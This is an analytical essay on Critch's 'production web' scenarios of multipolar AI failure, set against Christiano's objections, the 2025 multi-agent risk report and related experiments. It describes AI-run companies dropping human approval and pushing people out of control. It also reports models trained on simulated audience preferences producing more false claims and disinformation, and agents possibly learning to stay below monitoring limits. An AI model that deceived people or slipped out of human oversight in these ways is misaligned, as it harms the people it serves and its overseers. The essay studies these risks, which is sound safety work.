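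Critch's reply concerned a different disadvantage. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them comes to care more about efficient business, and its automated companies make that culture more productive. The other culture feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop. The advantage at each step is "small enough not to trigger regulatory oversight", but the advantages add up.

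An advantage is unlikely to be both that small and that powerful. Critch estimated the extinction risk for this century, and a fall from 90 to 10 per cent between 2021 and 2100 would require a constant $s$ of about 0.056. After ten years, companies with that advantage would have grown about 75 per cent more than the others, which a government would probably notice. Critch's scenario is more plausible if the advantage starts small and increases, or if companies copy each other.

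Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence. Critch answered that others who wanted influence would find it easiest to invest in the subculture or copy it, and that its members could coordinate because they all wanted power. Christiano agreed that this would be an advantage once the subculture was ahead, but thought it didn't explain how the subculture would get ahead. Companies that compete for profit have no reason to share their methods freely with foreign rivals, and those that did would fall behind. This is a strong objection to the claim about coordination but a weaker one to the claim about copying, since a rival can often imitate a visible policy, such as abolishing human approval, without help.

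The cost of human approval may explain the early advantage better than shared values do. In another invented example, companies without checks grow at 20 per cent a year, and human approval adds one day to each round of business. If growth is proportional to the number of rounds a company completes, then

$$s = 0.2 \times \frac{d}{w+d},$$

where $w$ is the time the machines need for a round and $d$ is the delay for approval.

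| Machine time per round | Share of time spent waiting for people | $s$ | Years for careful companies to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9% | 0.018 | 242 |
| 1 day | 50% | 0.10 | 44 |
| 1 hour | 96% | 0.192 | 23 |

The approval takes one day in every row, but because the machines get faster, a check that takes up almost none of a company's time in the early years can later take up most of it. This supports Critch's account of boards that gradually stop meeting their AI chief executives.

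But people can stay in control without approving every deal. A board could set general rules, inspect a sample of decisions, or let the company run at full speed and decide only how to use the profits. Christiano had something like the last option in mind, which requires software that people can trust without constant supervision. He said companies would lose little by keeping control unless it turned out to be hard to align a single AI system with a single principal.

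Both can therefore be right about the costs they describe. A rich economy can easily afford to feed people and leave them some land, but supervising fast, unreliable software is expensive. The production web depends on the cost of supervision, so the size of the early advantage Critch describes depends largely on how well alignment research succeeds.

Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the small differences this argument relies on. In the simple model, if a tax takes a fraction $\tau$ of the wealth of companies without checks each year and gives it to the careful ones, the careful companies' share stops falling at $\tau/s$. A tax of 1 per cent would hold it at half the market if $s$ is 0.02, but at only 5 per cent if $s$ is 0.2. Governments would also have to keep the tax in place, whereas in version 1c they loosen the rules.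 Christiano expected low-tax countries to win out even more slowly than high savers. That seems too confident if companies can move, because a country can gain a large company in a year without outgrowing other countries.

### What happens to AI agents under selection?

Experiments can test whether competition changes the traits of AI agents, though they can't yet settle how much market share a company gains by dropping human control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test at the level of adoption. Twelve copies of a language model played a game in which one agent at a time could give part of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. Everyone did best if everyone gave, but each agent could gain by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. Donors saw some of the recipient's recent behaviour, so a reputation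 for generosity could bring an agent more gifts.

After twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents joined them, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare the end of a generation to users replacing assistants that are doing worse than their neighbours'.

Under the same selection rule, cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose strongly in three runs and failed in two. In the successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes therefore suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity for cooperation to grow. Competition for survival didn't automatically make the agents selfish, which counts against the simplest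 reading of Hendrycks.

Selection may not have caused GPT-4o's decline. In its best run, the newcomers often gave less than the survivors whose advice they had just read. The model may have written more cautious strategies each time, no matter which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would put new agents into a fixed population, which they didn't do. They also used only one game and never mixed different models in one group.

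Hammond and colleagues use this experiment as their case study of selection pressures, but they misreport its results, even though Edward Hughes is an author of both works. They write that Gemini cooperated least and that Claude's cooperation was consistently high. In the original, GPT-4o cooperated least, behind Gemini 1.5 Flash, and cooperation failed in two of Claude's five runs. Those two runs matter here because they are the best evidence that the same model under the same selection pressure can either cooperate or fail to.

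Adoption had a clearer effect in the later simulation by Willis and colleagues, where copying the highest earners spread selfish assistants.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied selection during training. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played twenty people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of the messages.

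Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. These results are for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
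| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone. The audience preferred certain pitches, and false claims were part of what made them attractive.

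The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, or about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the original model. In their summary, they also pair this rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much more convincing because the rate almost tripled, though Llama's rate fell.

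The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, the models still became more persuasive. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training worked on humans, but it doesn't show they were deceived.

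Each model in this experiment competed against its own drafts rather than against rival companies. The experiment therefore supports a modest part of Critch's story, the part in which software trained for productive business practices acquires objectives nobody chose. It doesn't test whether a company would remove human approval, or how much the company would gain by doing so.

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI rejected the job because of its political content. A developer can therefore refuse some kinds of selection, like Boudry and Friederich's careful breeder. But El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for social media engagement or for sales, and sales training is the kind that Critch's companies would want.

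## Does the network of companies become an agent with its own goals?

In El and Zou's experiment, training led individual models to behave in ways nobody had asked for. The 2025 report's sixth risk factor, emergent agency, instead covers goals and capabilities that belong to a group of agents but to none of its members. The production web has such a capability, because its companies as a group can do without outside suppliers, though no single company can. It is much more doubtful that the web has a goal. Critch's phrase "maximizing production" describes the companies' behaviour well, but ordinary competition explains nearly all of that behaviour.

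### Termites and moderation bots

Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from an accumulation of individual actions. If a thousand picnickers each drop a wrapper, the park has a serious litter problem, but the crowd hasn't done anything beyond what each picnicker did.

Their main example is a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could, so mound-building is an emergent capability. The colony may also have an emergent goal, because assuming that it wants a mound predicts a good deal about the colony, while assuming the same of a single termite predicts little about its movements. Goals and capabilities are separate here, because a group could have a goal and be bad at achieving it.

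Several harmless tools can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues imagine one system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that makes new chemicals. If they test and improve their results together, they might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. The production web becomes self-sufficient in much the same way, so it easily fits the capability half of the category.

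Hammond and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which it is reasonable to say that a system has a goal when this helps to predict what the system does. The test doesn't depend on what the system feels or understands. As an example, they describe moderation bots on a social network that gradually manipulate users' political views, although each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted content.

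In that example, a side effect can easily be mistaken for a goal. Suppose the bots push users towards one party because angry posts about the other party keep people reading. If cat videos became more engaging than angry posts, bots with a political goal would look for another way to change people's politics. If these bots wouldn't, the political shift was a by-product, and we can predict their behaviour just as well by assuming they only seek engagement. Human extinction in Critch's stories also looks like a by-product. The companies use up the oxygen, but nothing suggests that they would pursue people who had found their own supply.

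Emergent agency is the only risk in the report without a case study of its own. Hammond and colleagues explain in a footnote that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models, and none that posed an obvious risk. They mention an experiment by Werfel and colleagues (2014), in which simple robots modelled on termites built large structures without central control.

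### What would a goal add to competition?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses "maximizing production" to describe each company rather than the web, so the phrase doesn't fit well as an emergent goal. The web's own goal would have to be broader, such as maximizing the whole web's production even when that hurts a particular company.

Competition and a shared goal mostly lead to the same predictions. You would expect more automation, cheaper goods and more factories under either. You would also expect the web to recover from damage, so recovery isn't evidence of a shared goal. The predictions differ when a company would have to give something up for the others, as in these invented cases.

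| Situation | If the companies only compete | If the web has its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| A court closes a mine | A rival expands to win its customers | Another mine expands to keep up production |
| A flood wall would cost 10 and save each of 1,000 companies 0.05 | No company builds it alone, because it would spend 10 to save 0.05 | A company builds it, because the web saves 50 |
| An old factory occupies a site that others could use better | It stays until someone pays it enough to leave | It closes without payment |

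Contracts complicate the comparison because the companies are excellent negotiators, so they could agree to pay 0.01 each for the wall and all gain. An observer would therefore have to look for sacrifices that companies make without being compensated under any contract.

The slow versions of the story contain no such sacrifice, though Version 1d comes closest. When one automated organisation builds free houses, others subsidise it because they benefit from the public's better opinion of such organisations. Each would enjoy some of that goodwill even if it paid nothing, so the case resembles the flood wall example a little. But a few rich organisations might gain more from the goodwill than they pay.

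Later in the same version, the three organisations covering the Earth with factories divide the planet into sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of war with the others. A single agent that wanted as much production as possible would have no reason to defend one part of itself against another. By Dennett's test, these organisations are better described as competing agents than as a single agent.

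### Why Critch advises against calling it an agent

Critch expected some readers to treat a RAAP as an agent and warned that this "would introduce more confusion than it's worth". He also cited Turchin and Denkenberger, who had described an economy of this kind as non-agentic and "created by market forces".

Critch prefers to describe competitive pressure as a control loop, which keeps bringing a system back to the same course. A thermostat is an example. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heating until the room is warm again, but it doesn't lock the window beforehand, as an agent that wanted a warm room might. Similarly, if a company closes, competition can replace it without anything in the economy having planned for the closure.

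For readers who still want to think of RAAPs as agents, Critch offers an informal definition. An agent $R$ is a RAAP running on the agents $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ if:

1. $R$'s boundary cuts across the boundaries of those agents.
2. $R$ tends to keep functioning if you interfere with the part of it that runs on one of them.

A boundary here is the notional line between an agent and its environment. To cut across the companies' boundaries, $R$ would have to include part of each company and leave out the rest. For example, it might consist of every company's purchasing and negotiating software but not the companies' boards. It would meet the second condition if it kept working after one company shut its software down.

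The production web could plausibly meet both conditions in the definition of a RAAP, but neither condition mentions a goal. The definition assumes there is an agent and specifies when that agent is also a RAAP, so it can't settle whether the web is an agent. Critch thought the definition might inspire interesting research, but didn't recommend using it to interpret the stories.

Gilbert's account of RAAPs relies on market roles rather than particular firms, and it doesn't require a collective mind either. Commenting as tkgilbert, Gilbert added that multipolar failure would most likely come through particular forms of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

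Gilbert's argument compares roles with individual firms, though, so it doesn't rule out a group agent. The jobs in a company often explain its conduct better than who holds them, but it is still useful to say that the company wants to grow. Whether the network is an agent or a process matters for policy because a government can bargain with or threaten an agent, but can stop a process only by changing the conditions that keep it going.

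Readers of the essay disagreed about how important agency is. One praised Critch for showing that AI could be disastrous without any agent taking over the world. Another replied that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the essay distracted people from them.

### What would hold the goal?

Christiano pointed out that competition makes companies produce but doesn't make them value production for its own sake. People already work and save a great deal in order to get other things. Christiano saw two ways that something in the web could come to value production as an end. Someone who wanted production only as a means might delegate to an AI system that pursued it as an end, which would be ordinary misalignment. Otherwise, a new goal-directed system distinct from every company would have to form. Christiano objected that Critch hadn't described such a system or explained how it would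 arise.

Critch later suggested that some parts of each company are especially good at making deals with other companies, and that they gradually take over the company because their deals succeed. In his account, competition selects these parts for speed and simplicity, so they are less aligned with human survival than the original company was. Each of their decisions still looks good for the company at the time. If these parts cooperated closely enough, they could be the system Christiano asked about, and they would meet the first condition of Critch's definition.

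Christiano doubted that the companies would cooperate so well. A monopoly in the web, for instance, would charge other companies whatever price brought it the most profit. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited.

Standard economics supports Critch on this narrow point. Suppose people buy $100-P$ tonnes of metal at a price of $P$. A mine with no rivals spends 20 on the ore for each tonne of metal, and a smelter with no rivals turns the ore into metal at no further cost.

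| | Each sets its own price | They agree on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of metal | 80 | 60 |
| Tonnes sold | 20 | 40 |
| Mine's profit | 800 | 1,000 |
| Smelter's profit | 400 | 600 |

Without an agreement, the mine charges 60 for the ore and the smelter adds another 20. If they reach one, they sell twice as much metal and have 1,600 to share instead of 1,200. The table shows a split in which each company gains 200. An outsider who saw output double might conclude that the companies valued production, although both wanted only profit. This kind of cooperation is therefore not evidence of a shared goal.

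A group can have its own goals in a more ordinary way. A corporation has a board, accounts and a procedure for settling internal disputes, so it is usually easy to say what holds its goals and how they arose. Critch describes no similar structure for the production web. If the companies later adopted a common planning system that could overrule each of them, Christiano's question would be easy to answer.

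### One measure of coordination, step by step

Researchers have since tried to measure when a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents weren't told how many others were playing or what the others had guessed. After each round, they were told only whether the total was too high or too low.

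Identical agents are bad at this game. If the target is 45, ten agents that all choose 4 get 40, and ten that all choose 5 get 50. To succeed, some have to settle on higher numbers than others without discussing it.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, if a stairway light has a switch at each end, you need to know the positions of both switches, and how they are wired, to work out whether the light is on.

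One of Riedl's tests, the "practical criterion", works as follows:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each agent's guess. With a target of 45 and ten agents, a guess of 6 becomes +1.5.
2. Add up the results to get the group's error for that round.
3. Sort each series of numbers into low and high values.
4. Calculate how much the group's current error reveals about its error in the next round.
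5. Subtract what each agent's current guess reveals about the next group error by itself.
6. Compare the score with scores from shuffled data, to see how easily it could arise by chance.

If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s adjusted guess, the score is

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

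Suppose someone flips one of the two light switches every minute, choosing at random. The light alternates between on and off, so its current state predicts its next state perfectly and provides 1 bit of information. Neither switch provides any by itself, so the score is $1-0-0=1$.

Suppose that ten companies all raise their output one month and all cut it the next. Each month's total output perfectly predicts the next month's total, but so does any single company's output. The score is therefore $1-10\times 1=-9$, which is very low even though the companies move together completely.

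Riedl tested 600 groups, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The pooled evidence of synergy was very strong, with positive scores under all three prompts. But only about 3.5 per cent of the individual groups reached statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance.

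A positive score also didn't mean the agents were working well together. In another test, Riedl measured how much three agents at a time revealed about the group's next error. This was about zero under the first two prompts and clearly positive under the third. Even then, the third agent added almost nothing to what the most informative pair revealed. Riedl's explanation is that the agents couldn't see each other, so they all adjusted to the same "too high" or "too low" feedback. Companies that respond to the same market price might produce a similar pattern.

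The groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy, meaning information that several agents duplicate, did better, but neither predicted success by itself. Riedl suggests that a group needs redundancy to agree on a goal and synergy to divide up the work. The experiment used only one game, and Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought or consciousness.

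### Could it detect a production web?

Riedl's method, at least in its current form, probably can't show whether the network of companies has developed its own goals. Riedl gave the agents their target and then measured how they approached it, so the experiment didn't test whether a group can develop a goal nobody gave it. Anyone applying the method to the production web would first have to guess the network's goal, for example total output, and could easily guess wrong.

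The companies may also be too similar for their network to count as emergent. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system is emergent only if it has synergy, which requires parts that differ from each other. Cloned or tightly coupled parts provide only redundant information. Critch's companies run variants of one algorithm and face the same pressure, so their score could be far below zero, as it was for the ten companies that moved together.

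Steady growth also lowers the score, because if every company expands each year, the output of any one of them helps to predict the total. Riedl's most cautious analysis removes trends over time from the data. Doing the same for the production web would remove the growth that makes "maximizing production" a plausible description.

Riedl and Rosas also associate synergy with fragility, because losing one part can destroy information that depended on all of them, while redundant information survives. A very robust RAAP also survives the loss of individual agents, so it may show little synergy. In that case, a low synergy score should not reassure a regulator.

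Measuring emergence in the world economy is also difficult in practice because there is only one such economy, whereas Riedl could pool the results of hundreds of groups. The full method becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so researchers simplify it or study pairs and triplets. Hammond and colleagues add that measuring emergence may require information about deployed agents that outsiders, including other AI developers, don't have. They also cite a method by Sourbut and colleagues (2024) that measures individual and collective alignment separately, which is closer to what is needed for the production web. However, they consider the practical usefulness of such methods unproven.

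### General intelligence spread across many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) focus more on the capabilities of a group of agents than on its goals. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents with complementary skills. All five work at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also contributed to the 2025 report.

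Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent assigns the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. With enough skills and good ways of finding and hiring each other, such agents might together cover the whole range of human work, possibly without a central coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage this division of labour, because a cheap specialist is often good enough.

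They give fully automated firms as one example of a group that such agents might form, and they think a group agent may have motives distinct from its members'. A patchwork that includes human workers would still count in a weaker sense if the AI agents set all the objectives and hired people only for narrow tasks. By that standard, some companies in Critch's story might qualify long before they stop employing people.

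A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would also require a tamper-proof record of transactions and automatic brakes on suspicious activity. Because agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, they want some triggers to be secret and changeable.

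This approach suits the production web better than Riedl's score does, because companies that trade more and more with each other should appear as an increasingly dense cluster, even if they are near-copies. But the transaction record would have to exist before the companies moved to untraceable currencies, as they do in version 1a. Detection was also still only a plan. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork idea, lists detecting early AGI across networks of agents as an objective for its own monitoring system.

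A cluster of companies can be dense and capable without having a goal. Critch's ending can happen without one too, but it requires companies that can run without people, and a regulator could investigate that directly. Suppose a group of companies buys 40 per cent of its supplies from outsiders one year and 5 per cent ten years later. The fall is a warning, but the remaining 5 per cent might include a machine part that nobody in the group can make, which would still give outsiders some power over the group. The regulator would learn more by finding out how long the companies could keep running if all outside supplies stopped.

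## What in the stories do these categories leave out?

A group of companies could survive without outside supplies only if its members had shifted from buying from people to buying from one another. Hammond and colleagues describe such a shift, which they call "network rewiring", under network effects, their second risk factor. This is the closest the 2025 report comes to the self-contained economy of Critch's stories. The report also mentions an eventual loss of control. It covers in much less depth the steady competitive pressure, how easily one company can take another's role, the part that boards, banks and governments play, and the gradual exclusion of people.

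### Machines that prefer to deal with machines

A network consists of nodes, such as people or companies, and the connections between them, such as trade or messages. Hammond and colleagues expect interactions to get faster as AI systems replace people at the nodes. They also expect networks to grow larger, because software is easy to copy, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anyone.

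Rewiring is a change in who connects to whom. AI systems may choose each other over people because other AI systems are more available, faster, cheaper or more compatible, or out of bias. In one harmless case, bots meant to improve discussions on an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

Speed is the main reason in Critch's stories. The stories' consequences also overlap with those described by Hammond and colleagues, who warn that AI systems could become more central than anyone intended and that power or resources could become very unevenly distributed. They also mention phase transitions, in which gradual changes in a network suddenly transform its behaviour. The production web might go through one when it replaces its last essential outside supplier, although the volume of trade might barely change.

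Hammond and colleagues cite four works to support the idea that AI systems may prefer each other. One is an early version of *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an experiment by Laurito, Davis and colleagues. Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote it, also worked on the network effects section of Hammond and colleagues' report. The early version of *AI-AI Bias* covers consumer products and scientific papers but reports discrimination against humans only for products.

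The final version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), added films and some newer models. Its design follows studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. For each of 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, the researchers paired a description by a person with one by a language model. Five language models saw each pair in both orders and chose which item to buy or recommend. To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, thirteen research assistants also made choices, without knowing who had written what.

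| Item | Model that wrote the AI description | Language models chose the AI-described item | People chose the AI-described item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products but disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The language models' figures may understate their bias, because some models tend to pick whichever item comes first. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the AI-described item 90 per cent of the time. If each pair is shown in both orders, this model would choose the AI-described item in only $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times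 0.9 = 58$ per cent of cases.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) later reported a similar bias in models that screen résumés. The models preferred their own writing to people's, with self-preference rates of 68 to 92 per cent. The companies in the production web run variants of one algorithm, so a preference for their own style could lead them to favour one another over outsiders.

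The models in these experiments responded to a style of writing, and a human seller can get an AI to write the description, so the results don't show AI systems refusing to trade with people. Laurito and colleagues therefore consider two futures. In the first, AI systems remain assistants, and anyone who wants to sell to them effectively has to pay for a good writing assistant. The second, which they call speculative, is much closer to Critch's. In it, only AI agents and the firms that own advanced models have access to the best ones, and they gradually come to trade mainly with each other.

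### Would a bias shut people out?

A simple invented model suggests that bias alone would leave people with some of the trade. Let $a_t$ be the share of buying that AI-run companies do in year $t$. Suppose that AI buyers choose AI sellers 89 per cent of the time and human buyers choose them 36 per cent of the time, as in the product experiment, and that each group's share of sales this year becomes its share of buying next year. Then

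$$a_{t+1} = 0.89\,a_t + 0.36\,(1-a_t) = 0.36 + 0.53\,a_t.$$

The share settles at $a = 0.36/0.47$, or about 77 per cent. People keep the other 23 per cent indefinitely, even though the bias never weakens. They would lose it all only if AI buyers never chose them, which would raise the 0.89 to 1.

Rewiring can therefore explain how people lose most of their business, but it isn't enough to close the web. In the stories, the companies can also make everything they need, and their speed advantage grows until no human supplier is worth waiting for.

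### Loss of control, with nobody to blame

When Hammond and colleagues discuss what their findings mean for AI safety, they mention an eventual "loss of control" as a possible result of correlated and compounding failures, in which many systems go wrong in the same way or small problems add up. A behaviour that is tolerable in one system may be very harmful in a million, and inspecting one of them would not reveal this. The end of the production web fits this description fairly well, since one factory's use of water is harmless but the combined use of all the factories is fatal.

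However, loss of control is not one of the report's three failure modes or seven risk factors. The report says that people might lose control, but it doesn't define loss of control, include a case study of it, or provide a way to measure how much control people have lost.

The ethics discussion includes "accountability diffusion", which starts from the bystander effect, people's tendency to do less when others could also act. Hammond and colleagues expect responsibility to become even harder to assign when AI systems act together. They want ways to divide credit and blame among the systems, partly to give each system a reason to limit the harm they cause jointly.

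This only partly fits the production web. By the end of the story, people are certain the companies are the problem but can't stop them. Accountability would have to come much earlier, when directors decide to meet their AI chief executives less often. Dividing blame among the AI systems would miss those decisions, because people make them.

### A loop that keeps things on course

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world "on track" towards faster production and eliminates slower processes, including humans. Critch hopes that finding such loops will let people predict or change broad features of the future without knowing details such as whether banks automate or lose their business to automated rivals.

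The report's fourth risk factor, destabilising dynamics, includes runaway feedback, strategies that cycle without settling, and chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start can completely change the outcome. These are nearly the opposite of the trouble Critch describes, since he claims that even large differences at the start lead to the same outcome. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can "amplify or dampen" a system's behaviour, but their examples of harm are financial crashes, wars and ecological disasters, in which a disturbance grows.

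The report covers stable bad outcomes under conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma between boards, dropping human checks is an equilibrium, meaning neither board can gain by changing course alone. But an equilibrium is defined for a fixed set of players, and Critch is also concerned with what happens when someone removes a player and another takes its place.

In the model of biased buyers, closing AI-run companies lowers their share of buying only temporarily, while changing how buyers choose has a lasting effect. In an example where these companies start with 77 per cent of the buying, if a government closes enough of them to halve that share and nothing else changes, the share recovers to 56 per cent after a year and 74 per cent after four. If the government instead removes 60 per cent of the gap between AI and human buyers' preferences, AI buyers choose AI sellers about 57 per cent of the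 time, and the share settles at 46 per cent. The loop is built into the model, so the results clarify Critch's claim but are not evidence for it.

Some remedies for unstable systems would affect the production web only temporarily. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, like the halt in trading during the Flash Crash. A pause can stop a panic because it gives people time to calm down and look at what is happening. But companies in the production web would still be under pressure to produce, so they would have the same reason to automate when the pause ended. Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting how many agents can interact, perhaps through something like the congestion charges drivers pay on busy roads. Such a charge would suit the production web better because it would change the companies' incentives for as long as it was in force.

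The report does include the competitive pressure, but as a premise. In their introduction, Hammond and colleagues predict that autonomous, adaptive agents will have an advantage over systems "with humans in the loop", and give this as a reason to expect many such agents. They say they don't necessarily advocate building them. So the pressure that Critch wants to reduce is part of their explanation for why multi-agent risks will matter.

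The classifications may be right not to treat the loop as a law. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom, and that predicts competition will work differently in different industries. Critch also stresses that some robust processes are good. High-reliability organisations, for example, have routines that keep dangerous work safe whoever is on duty. Whether the loop pushes people out is therefore an open question for each industry, and we can't answer it from the stories.

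### The same ending with a different cast

An analyst has to list the agents and decide what each one's goals are before assigning one of the report's failure modes. The agents differ between versions of the production web story, so the analyst would have to repeat this work for each version, even though the outcome is always the same.

The risk factors suit the stories better because they depend less on the agents' goals. One of the report's concerns about networks sounds like interchangeability. Hammond and colleagues expect a few underlying models to power many AI agents, which would then share flaws and fail together. The remedies they recommend include using more varied models.

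Using more varied software would help if the production web's companies behave alike because their software shares a flaw, but it would do little if the cause is the position they are all in. A regulator could in principle test this by replacing the software at half the companies with an unrelated model. If those companies soon dropped their human checks too, the problem would lie more in their position than in the original software. Christiano would presumably expect well-aligned software to make a difference even in that position, so the result would also bear on his dispute with Critch.

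Critch borrows the sociological term "field" to describe the influence of position. A field is a social space in which people's surroundings explain their behaviour better than their free choices do. Critch concludes that preventing dangerous RAAPs is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result.

Hammond and colleagues discuss mechanism design, including methods in which a designer learns what payments will lead a group of agents to cooperate. They also warn that changing the agents' objectives is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested firms develop the agents. Critch has much the same doubt about aligning or shutting down one company's AI at a time, which he suspects could be even harder than changing the structure of society.

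### Boards, banks and governments

Much of the plot of the production web stories happens in human institutions. Boards stop checking, banks fall behind, courts apply the wrong test and governments compete for investment. Hammond and colleagues write mainly from a technical perspective, so they give these institutions little space and usually treat them as a source of remedies, such as governments funding research or helping developers test their agents together.

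In version 1c, governments are part of the problem because those that loosen their rules attract the companies. Hammond and colleagues count a race to the bottom on legislation as conflict, and they note that international oversight of AI has usually been slow. But most of their proposals for governments depend on governments being willing to act even when their neighbours don't.

Hammond and colleagues say more about people who supervise machines. They recommend never fully removing humans from the loop in high-stakes settings, but caution that a human presence doesn't guarantee control. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

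Like the missile operators, Critch's directors could intervene but don't. They hold back because of their rivals, not because they trust the machine. Training could make the operators more sceptical, but it wouldn't help the directors, who are already sceptical and need some assurance about their competitors.

One idea in the report could help explain why the auditors and banks fail. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social processes work only because the number of people, and what they can do, is limited. For example, an AI assistant could disrupt restaurant bookings by reserving a table at every restaurant in town and later cancelling all but one. They don't apply the idea to auditors, but it fits version 1a well. Auditors can follow a company's deals if people negotiate them at human speed, but not if software makes millions of them a day.

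### People who gradually stop mattering

People in Critch's stories lose one role after another, until they don't even matter as customers. Many of the steps look reasonable, and some are pleasant.

No category in the report covers this gradual exclusion. People appear in it as principals, supervisors or victims, but the failure modes depend on the AI agents' objectives and whether the agents should cooperate. The nearest idea on the human side is "agentic inequality", the advantage of people with powerful AI agents over people with weaker ones or none, but in the production web the owners of the most powerful agents die too. Hammond and colleagues were aware of gradual disempowerment, since one of the works they cite for loss of control is about it.

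There is a reasonable case for leaving out exclusion, since it may be a result of several mechanisms rather than a mechanism itself. The boards' failure to agree would explain why human checks disappear, and rewiring would explain why people lose business, so a separate category for exclusion might count the same things twice. Hammond and colleagues expect their risk factors to combine in this way.

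The disadvantage is that each evaluation could look acceptable while the overall situation got worse. Someone evaluating conflict might find that the boards had lost only a little, and someone evaluating networks might find that people still did a fair amount of trade. Neither would have to check whether people could still shut the system down.

Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring how often people deal with people, people with AI systems, and AI systems with each other, and watching for clusters of AI agents. This would help, because a steady fall in the first two would be a sign that people were being pushed out. But the frequency of contact doesn't measure how much control people have. The data would include 10,000 human interactions from a clerk who approves 10,000 AI decisions a day without reading them, and none from a director who could close a factory but never needs to.

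### What would each side do about it?

Critch only outlines the two remedies, aligning the agents and making the economy less competitive. Critch admits that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new way of dealing with each other was more cooperative than the old one.

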